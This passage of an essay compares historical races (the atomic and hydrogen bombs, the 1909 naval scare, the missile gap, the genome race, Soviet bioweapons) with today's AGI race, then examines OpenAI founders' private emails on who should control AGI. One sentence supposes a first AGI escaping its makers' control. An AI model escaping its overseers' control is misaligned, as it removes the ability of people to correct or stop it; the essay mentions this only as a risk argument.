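On July 17, 1945, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned the new president, Harry Truman. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. It also warned of a future in which rival powers had such weapons and cities everywhere faced "sudden annihilation", but it did not ask anyone to stop building bombs.

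Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the *Szilard Petition* before the United States bombed Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to it. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when a signer had left the project. Gene Dannen infers in his notes to the petition that the lists were for retaliation.

When Teller refused to sign, he said that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb just because they happened to build it. He also thought that using it in combat might convince the public that another war would be fatal.

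Szilard's 1939 letter helped start the project, while his 1945 petition changed nothing. In 1939 the government needed the physicists to build a bomb, but by July 1945 it had one. Employees of AI companies may likewise have more influence before a system works than after.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that oversaw nuclear weapons, then considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen. A commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, says the weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

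The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although it thought a concerted one had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and there was no limit to how large it could be. The committee concluded that using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians.

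The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. The other two present, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

Some people argued that the Russians might build the hydrogen bomb anyway. The committee's six-member majority replied that an American program would not deter them, and that if they used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority accepted the good-actor argument's premise that a rival might go ahead, but denied its other premise, that it matters much who gets the weapon first.

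These advisers were not opposed to nuclear weapons. The same report called for more atomic bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so the committee had its own program to protect. The advisers may also have objected to the hydrogen bomb partly because it looked unpromising. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about its uses later. He could not imagine the report having the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work.

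### The case for building it

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb could point to frightening events. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, lists the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, and the communist victory in China in 1949. The three best-known supporters were Teller, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission.

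Strauss made the plainest security argument for the hydrogen bomb, and he had no laboratory that stood to gain from the work. In November 1949 he urged Truman to give the bomb the highest priority, arguing that the Soviet government would not hold back for moral reasons.

Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in Washington that October, and they wanted their Berkeley laboratory to build the reactors that would supply its materials. The General Advisory Committee suggested that a laboratory near Chicago design any new reactors. If the government had taken all of the committee's advice, Berkeley would have had no part in the bomb or the reactors. Lawrence may still have been entirely sincere about the Soviet threat, but his laboratory also stood to gain from the decision he wanted.

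Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the early 1940s, so the Soviet atomic test cannot have been his original reason, although it may have been a good one. In October 1945 he told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it. His campaign for the bomb is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement to Szilard that scientists had no special right to decide how their bomb was used. Teller evidently felt entitled to a large say in which bombs the country built. The Nuclear Museum's *Ted Taylor’s Interview* suggests that Teller was not unusual. Taylor, who designed bombs at Los Alamos from 1948 to 1956, describes how "weaponeers" like himself helped drive the development of the hydrogen bomb.

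Truman approved the program on January 31, 1950. A State Department official later recalled that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when they said yes, replied that America had no choice. His reasoning did not address the committee's main argument that the United States would be safe even if the Russians built it.

Teller soon complained that Los Alamos was too slow and called for a second weapons laboratory to compete with it. The General Advisory Committee opposed this, but Lawrence, Strauss and the air force supported it. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, as a branch of Lawrence's existing laboratory. Two months later Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb. Livermore's first devices failed in 1953, though it went on to design many American warheads. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had helped to justify Livermore, a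 permanent institution that depended on continued weapons work, even though America had not needed it to build the hydrogen bomb first.

### Whether the Soviets would have held back

Unlike the German bomb, the Soviet program was real. In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm began studying a hydrogen bomb with several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. This work began 19 months before Truman's decision, so the decision cannot have prompted it.

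| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Discovery of the modern hydrogen bomb design | 1951 | 1954 |
| First full test of that design | November 1952 | November 1955 |

In August 1953, the Soviets also tested a less powerful bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The test made them look less than ten months behind the United States, when they were about three years behind.

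Sakharov, who led much of the Soviet work and later became a dissident, doubted that American restraint would have made any difference. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government already understood what the weapon could do, and that it would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued either way. This is the strongest evidence against the committee's hope that the United States could limit war by setting an example. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1949 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions, but he knew the Soviet system far better than the Americans did.

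The committee also argued that America could safely wait, and his testimony does not refute that. York, who had been Livermore's first director, later concluded that the advisers were basically correct and that following their advice would almost surely not have led to disaster. His judgment carries some weight because he had built his career on the decision he was criticizing. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one it dropped on Hiroshima. With weapons like that, it could have done terrible damage in retaliation while it developed its own hydrogen bomb.

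American work may also have helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, who attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb that American scientists held after the war, was passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Museum. It is still uncertain whether Soviet physicists found the modern design on their own. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several of them could have simultaneously had an idea that the American physicist Hans Bethe called a stroke of genius.

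When York wrote, he knew that the Soviets had needed until 1955, but Truman could not have known this in 1950. The Soviets had just built an atomic bomb years earlier than many Americans expected, and it was reasonable to fear another surprise. Truman's decision may have been defensible given what he knew, even if following the committee's advice would have turned out well.

### What the bombs can teach AI developers

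Belfield thinks that American scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, to counter a German program that hardly existed. He also cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviets were about to have far more long-range missiles. He worries that people concerned about AI safety will likewise overestimate China and so support an American sprint to AGI. He advises them to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining a sprint, to be suspicious when people demand secrecy, and to remember that neither bombs nor AGI can be built without experts.

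One reader objects that this relies on hindsight, and that building the bomb was the right decision given the chance that Hitler might get one. Belfield largely agrees, calling the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on the information they had at the time. But the objection does not apply to everything that happened later, because the work sped up even though Goudsmit and Stimson had good evidence by late 1944 that the race was over.

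Another reader points out that Belfield chose two cases that support his warning and only briefly mentioned cases where a country underestimated its rival. Belfield replies that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show that most races are imaginary. His follow-up article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says that some sprints are not mistaken and recommends gathering intelligence before deciding. For the hydrogen bomb, intelligence would have confirmed that there was a rival but would not have settled whether the United States needed to stay ahead of it.

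Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies can use their competitors' products, so they don't need an Alsos mission to find out whether they have any competitors. Belfield's question about whether the race is real applies much better to China's intentions than to the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Truman could have ordered the Manhattan Project to stop without losing revenue, whereas a company that stops loses customers and perhaps its funding. Researchers can protest more easily by leaving an AI company, since they can usually say why they quit, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. But they can also join a competitor or start one, which no physicist at Los Alamos could do.

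The bombs also differ from AGI in ways that weaken the case for racing to build AGI. The Allies had good reason to expect that a bomb would stay under their control, and it could have deterred Germany from using its own even if Germany had built one first. A second AGI would not obviously protect anyone from a first one that had escaped its makers' control.

Belfield imagined a future sprint costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of American output as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Goldman Sachs's forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years averages over 16 times as much per year, though it covers far more than the search for AGI. Companies have therefore started a sprint without the government project he feared. His advice about checking before a race begins comes too late for them, and it is more useful for them to learn how hard it was to stop in 1944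 and 1945.

*Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends writing down at the start of a project what would make you leave it. A company could do the same by stating what evidence about its rivals would make it slow down. The condition would have to be one that evidence could meet before the race ended, unlike the standard set by Groves, who wanted every doubt about the German bomb removed.

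## Battleships, missiles, the human genome and biological weapons

The German bomb program was a weak rival, but one false alarm shows little about rivals in general. In four other races, people also argued that they could not wait. The same questions apply to each: who said speed was necessary, what they stood to gain, what the rival was actually doing, and how the race affected caution.

### The naval scare of 1909

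In early 1909 British ministers heard that Germany was secretly building battleships ahead of its published schedule. Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. Only dreadnoughts counted as modern, a type named after the British ship of 1906 that made every earlier battleship obsolete. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that by building the ship, Britain had wiped out its own lead in older ships and given Germany a chance to catch up.

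The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. It now expected 17 and thought 21 possible. The Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour, predicted 25. In the spring of 1912, Germany had 10, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, or nine, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a history critical of the arms trade.

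The best-known person calling for speed was H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works. His company had invested in a plant for making big guns, but the plant stood idle because larger firms got the orders. From May 1906 he warned the government that Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, was expanding enormously. On March 3, 1909, he met the prime minister at Downing Street, and ten days later the government published a naval budget with a £2.8 million increase. Arming All Sides concludes that the meeting profoundly affected policy. Mulliner also claimed credit, saying in a letter that the government had accepted his conclusions. A newspaper in the Papers Past archive reported the letter in December 1909.

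The dates don't support him. Seligmann found that the navy's senior admirals had signed a statement vouching for the German acceleration in January, seven weeks before the meeting. The Admiralty had known since 1905 that Krupp was expanding, and when Mulliner first wrote, an officer noted that his information needed confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The Admiralty's evidence that Germany was building early came mainly from the naval attaché in Berlin and from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who spied for it on business trips. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, he walked out on the ice outside and saw workers building a battleship whose contract was not due for another month.

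Seligmann credits the Admiralty with filtering out suspect sources such as Mulliner. But Dawson was a senior manager at Vickers, which was one of only two firms that had been selling the Admiralty mountings for its 12-inch guns, as Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, shows. He therefore had at least as strong a financial interest in new battleships as Mulliner did. The Admiralty seems to have overlooked this interest, although it distrusted Mulliner, an outsider, because of his. What Dawson reported seeing was still accurate.

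Germany had promised two ships to their builders months early. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted this in March 1909 and said he had wanted a better price. One of the shipyards also wanted to avoid laying off workers. But large German warships still took 36 to 40 months to build, and neither ship entered service early. British intelligence officers had studied Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories but had not noticed that armor plate usually arrived late and that officials kept changing the designs.

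The minister in charge of the navy, Reginald McKenna, was almost certainly sincere. The prime minister had appointed him to resist naval spending, yet he risked his career by threatening to resign unless the government built more ships. He was still wrong about how many battleships Germany would have.

Britain approved eight dreadnoughts in 1909, after ordering two the year before. Mulliner's campaign had embarrassed the government, and he had to resign. In late July, according to Hansard (1909), his old firm was still only bidding for work, but large orders followed under his successor, a rear admiral. The scare also made later restraint harder. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, proposed that both countries stop building warships for a year. Tirpitz had his own reasons to refuse, but the false alarm gave him an excuse to dismiss the idea as another dishonest British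 maneuver, "like the Mulliner scare".

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Critics of President Dwight Eisenhower called the difference the "missile gap".

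The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force intelligence had assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy American bases and cities, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and looked for evidence that the Soviets were building them. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then studied the tail numbers on Soviet bombers and found that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast collapsed, and according to Kaplan, the Air Force replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

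Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecasts issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

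The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defense budget. When few missiles could be seen, it said that American spy planes had not photographed the right places. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and missiles, suggested that the Soviets were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building a force of the predicted size could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find evidence of such a workforce.

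But self-interest can't explain the whole error. The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, and CIA analysts, whose agency had no missiles to buy, shared the Air Force's belief that the Soviets wanted a large force as soon as possible. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence with different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate. The American army and navy also came closer. By June 1961 they thought the Soviets had only "a few" launchers, while the Air Force thought there were at least 120. But they had a financial interest too, since a small Soviet force would leave more money for them. A president could not have worked out which service was right from what each one wanted.

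Contractors and politicians adopted the high estimates. Thomas Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, and a former aide to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president. In August 1958 Lanphier and Symington told the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA knew of. Dulles had the claim investigated, but nobody could substantiate it. Lanphier's sources may have been counting shorter-range missiles.

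Symington then went to Eisenhower. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he argued that the CIA's count of tests was too low to be consistent with its own forecast of the Soviet force. He was right that the two were inconsistent, but the error was in the forecast. Eisenhower replied that analysts had made a similar mistake about Soviet bombers. He also warned against buying a weapon too soon, because engineers would then spend their time fixing mistakes that a little more development would have avoided.

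Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected "overzealous missilemakers" of stirring up demand for bigger programs, and presented Lanphier as an example. Lanphier left Convair amid accusations that he was trying to win it business, and campaigned for another six months. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Lanphier, 1986*, he denies that his motives were political but accepts that Eisenhower saw him as an example of the arms industry's undue influence. He gave up a well-paid job to continue the argument, which suggests that he believed it.

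John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap, and his defenders have said he didn't know the secret intelligence. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on July 23, 1960. But Dulles may not have corrected him. That summer Dulles favored an estimate of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, and the first successful American spy satellite did not fly until August. Kennedy could have believed in the gap and also found it useful.

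### Ellsberg's discovery

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. From 1959, RAND's staff received Soviet missile estimates only from the Air Force, and few of them knew that other agencies' figures were much lower. When they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 missiles, they thought they were being generous. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg recalls that his Air Force colleagues considered the Army's and Navy's estimates close to treason.

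In August 1961 he heard at Strategic Air Command that its commander, Thomas Power, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. The next month, someone at the Pentagon told him, in a breach of security, that they had four. He could not tell his colleagues at RAND, because they would all have lost their access to secrets. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) gives the official figure that month as 10 to 25, which allowed for launchers that satellites might have missed. The Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. The State Department's later *National Intelligence Estimate* confirms that the Soviets deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers.

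Ellsberg thought the discovery should have changed American policy. The Soviets had had four years since their first test to build a force that could destroy American bases, but hadn't done so. Yet when an official group studied the new figures, it asked only whether the United States had enough missiles, not whether it had too many. According to Ellsberg, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could not justify more than about 400 of the new Minuteman missiles but feared that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The United States built 1,000, continuing the program after learning that its rival was weak, as it had with the atomic bomb.

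Ellsberg goes beyond the evidence when he concludes that the Soviets were not seeking world conquest and would probably have agreed to keep ICBM numbers very low. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and crews could not keep it fueled for long. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had kept the force small because they decided to wait for a better missile. By mid-1964, American analysts estimated that the Soviets had over 200 ICBM launchers. In 1961 the Soviets also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of targets in Western Europe. The Soviet Union was a dangerous rival, but its ICBM buildup came several years later than forecast.

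Some of the blame belongs to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who said in February 1959 that his country was already mass-producing ICBMs. He wanted to look strong, but he helped provoke an American buildup that left him further behind. The gap also harmed diplomacy. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American spy plane sent to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

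### The race for the human genome

Both sides in the genome race knew they had a rival. The Human Genome Project, a public effort funded mainly by the US government and the British medical charity the Wellcome Trust, began in 1990 and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it by 2001 for about a tenth of the cost.

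Both sides said they were hurrying for the public good. Celera's slogan was "Discovery can't wait", and Venter argued that faster sequencing would bring medical benefits sooner. The public project's leaders argued they had to hurry to keep a company from controlling the genome. Their laboratories posted new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes. Venter told Congress in 1998 that the company would seek patents on 100 to 300 genes, but by October 1999 it had filed preliminary applications on about 6,500.

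The public scientists were making a version of the good-actor argument, but their funding and their place in history also depended on not losing to Celera. Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support for sequencing. Celera's parent company made the leading sequencing machines and sold them to both sides, so it could profit whoever won.

The race sped up the public project, which moved its deadline for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier deadline for a rough draft, later brought forward to the spring of 2000. The two sides discussed working together, but the talks failed over Celera's commercial rights to the combined data. On June 26, 2000, they announced their drafts jointly at the White House. John Sulston, who had led the British part of the public project, recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) that officials picked the date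 because it suited President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair, and that neither side was quite ready.

The drafts were rough. The public one lacked about 10% of the part of the genome that contains most genes, and had about 150,000 gaps. Public scientists had criticized Venter's plan because it would leave gaps, but they accepted gaps in their own draft. Celera broke the whole genome into millions of random fragments and used computers to reassemble them. The public laboratories first divided it into large pieces whose positions they knew. Celera added the public data to its own, and scientists argued for years about whether its method would have worked without the public data.

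The loss of quality was mostly temporary. The public laboratories closed nearly all the gaps in that part of the genome by April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule, though nobody published a complete human genome until 2022. Scientists could use the draft in the meantime, and its gaps endangered no one. By contrast, a developer that loses control of a powerful AI may not get the chance to release a corrected version.

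The fear of Celera also had some basis. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes in the public domain from the start. Celera's sequencing a gene first reduced later research and product development on it by 20% to 30%, even though Celera's restrictions ended once the public project sequenced the gene too. It therefore mattered who sequenced a gene first. The comparison does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because the public project might then have taken longer to sequence all the genes.

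### A rival that cheated

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Military leaders had wanted to keep some of the program. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be reliable on a battlefield, and poorer countries might have learned from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb.

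In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

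Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, was one of the people who pressed for this. He persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible and that the country was falling behind the West. Soviet biology was indeed behind, largely because Stalin's government had suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov may have believed in the threat, but like Lawrence with the hydrogen bomb, he also wanted the military money, which gave his field the laboratories and equipment it lacked.

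The Soviets were racing against an American biological weapons program that no longer existed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that double agents had fed the Soviets false information about a secret American program. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet resources helped justify a Soviet weapons program that threatened the United States.

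In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. American officials suspected the truth, but they lacked firm evidence of the scale of the wider program until a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty.

The Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest counterexample to the idea that feared rivals are usually imaginary. Anyone who warned in 1972 that the Soviets would sign the treaty and cheat was right, though most arms control experts would have thought the warning too pessimistic. Aschenbrenner's fear that a country would secretly break an AI treaty is therefore reasonable, at least if the treaty has no inspections.

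But the case supports inspections more than racing. An American program would not have stopped the Soviet one, since the Soviets already believed the Americans had one. The United States was not attacked for having stopped, and the known victims of the Soviet program lived near its own laboratory. The United States could withstand being deceived because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. If AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage, a country that had kept its promise might have nothing comparable, so it would need to detect cheating in much less than 17 years.

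### Comparing the races

| Race | Who called for speed | What they stood to gain | What the rival was doing | What happened to caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | The Admiralty and gunmakers | Ships and orders | Germany ordered two ships early but built no faster | Britain approved eight ships, and a later proposal for a pause met with distrust |
| Missiles | The Air Force, Convair and Democratic candidates | Budgets, contracts and votes | The Soviets were waiting for a better missile | The United States built 1,000 Minutemen even after it learned the truth |
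| Human genome | Celera and the public project | Profits for one, funding and credit for both | Each was racing openly | Both announced incomplete drafts, which the public project later corrected |
| Biological weapons | Soviet scientists and officers | Money and laboratories | The United States had stopped | The Soviets broke a treaty, and a leak killed more than 60 people |

The feared rivals were all real. Germany had a growing navy, the Soviets were developing missiles, and Celera restricted its data. The worst errors were about what a rival was doing and how fast, and secrecy made these errors worse. Americans overestimated Soviet missiles and knew too little about Soviet germ weapons, while the Soviets suspected an American germ program that had ended. The genome scientists made no comparable mistake, because Venter had announced his plans publicly.

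People who called for speed usually had something to gain from it, as AI companies do when they cite China in their lobbying. That is a good reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. Dawson accurately reported what he saw on the ice although he had a financial interest, while McKenna was too alarmed even though he had a political interest in spending less. The public genome scientists had careers to protect, but they were right that Celera's restrictions would slow research.

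In 1909 and again in the late 1950s, officials assumed that a rival would build everything it could. Counting China's chips and researchers could lead to the same mistake. The opposite mistake is to treat a rival's promise as proof. Satellites in 1961 and a defector in 1989 provided the most useful evidence because they showed what the rival was actually doing.

The four cases show that these things happen, but not how often. They can refute a claim that feared rivals are always imaginary, or that a rival always cheats. A developer can't use them to estimate the chance that its own fear is justified, because they aren't a random sample of races. They are famous, and what made them famous affects what they seem to teach. A false alarm becomes famous when it leads to a scandal, and a broken treaty when a defector exposes it. Few people remember an alarm that officials checked and dropped, or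 a forecast that turned out to be about right.

This selection bias can make false alarms seem more common than they are. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack, reviewed the government's forecasts from the 1960s. He found that after the missile gap, American officials had mostly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. Wohlstetter had long argued for taking the Soviet threat more seriously, so he had a reason to look for those errors, but they were real, and they are much less famous than the missile gap.

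## Internal documents and control of the companies

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, and the lawsuit brought out emails, text messages and private notes in which the founders argued about who should control AGI. These documents are better evidence of motive than essays written for the public, because the founders wrote most of them before they had a product to sell, and only to each other or themselves. They became public less than ten years after they were written, while much of the evidence about the atomic bomb makers' motives came out decades after the Second World War.

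### The argument for beating Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked. Altman was making the good-actor argument, but he did not explain in the email why Google should not be first. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the court documents on LessWrong, includes the email.

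A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." An argument against letting Google control AGI had quickly led to a plan for Altman and four billionaires to control it. However, the project had no staff yet, and Altman wanted to keep researchers' pay independent of what they built so that money would not sway them. By November the plan included two outside directors and required board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

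Musk's fear of Google seems to have been real. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Like Groves, he thought it safer to overestimate a rival than to underestimate one, and he had told colleagues so, but overestimating a rival was also a reason to go faster. He did overestimate Google. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google had to catch up.

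OpenAI's founders knew that their moral position was useful. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers for OpenAI's first employees in December 2015, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay, but he also reported that the employees felt great because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI did not completely hide this. Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker, saying that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology but not mentioning recruitment.

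### The dispute over control in 2017

By mid-2017 the founders thought that AGI would cost far more than donors would give. Sutskever estimated that one of Google's laboratories had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI could have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Competition with Google created the need for money, but Sutskever hoped to buy enormous institutional power with it. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it.

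Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. In September he proposed that he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected to lose that control quickly as the board grew to as many as 16 members. However, his terms required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment, so his four appointees could have kept him in control for as long as they wanted. In April 2016 he had written that he and the others created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

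In August, Brockman and Sutskever talked to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. According to her notes, they could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he put in enough time. But they insisted on an "ironclad" guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, a demand Musk found "very annoying".

They nearly accepted his terms anyway, but on September 20 they sent Musk and Altman a letter, which OpenAI (2024) later published. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him, even though he said he didn't want it. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk ended the talks nine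 minutes after they sent the letter.

The letter criticized Altman almost as strongly. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could not fully trust his judgment, because they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and his reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not challenged Musk over control because they were thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years.

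This private admission is unusually good evidence because it did not benefit the people who made it. The letter also risked driving away Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, who gave it $38 million over several years, so Brockman and Sutskever must have cared about something besides money. But refusing Musk control also kept more of it for themselves and Altman, and warning of dictatorship was a strong argument in a negotiation over board seats. Altman gained the most from the dispute, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes as the power struggle that led to his becoming chief executive.

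One LessWrong reader of the emails suspects that Musk and Altman would have found fault with whoever was ahead, not only Google, because people like them want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else. The reader predicts that such people will seldom think seriously about joining someone else's project to improve it. Altman's first email fits the prediction, since it goes straight from the problem of Google to the idea of a new project. But the reader adds that people who think this way are sometimes right.

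### Brockman's private notes

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's private notes from November 2017, written after the talks failed. OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He thought they had a "great position of power" that could vanish quickly. He also worried that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie".

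According to OpenAI, Brockman was considering an offer from Musk that he and Sutskever never accepted, so they never told the lie. In the same notes, Brockman records Sutskever's feeling that it would be morally wrong to push Musk out. He also ranks the options: a for-profit with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then leaving to start something else. The notes are more credible than an email because Brockman was not trying to persuade anyone, but people also write down thoughts they later reject.

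Both sides quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers said he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. The full notes of that call show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into something that is essentially philanthropic and also a B-corp or an ordinary company, and adding that they must "not lose moral high ground". OpenAI began its 2024 selection of emails in November 2015, five months after Altman proposed his panel of five. OpenAI also recalls Musk saying that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and talking about his children controlling AGI. If accurate, these remarks are strong evidence about Musk's motives, but they are an opponent's recollections.

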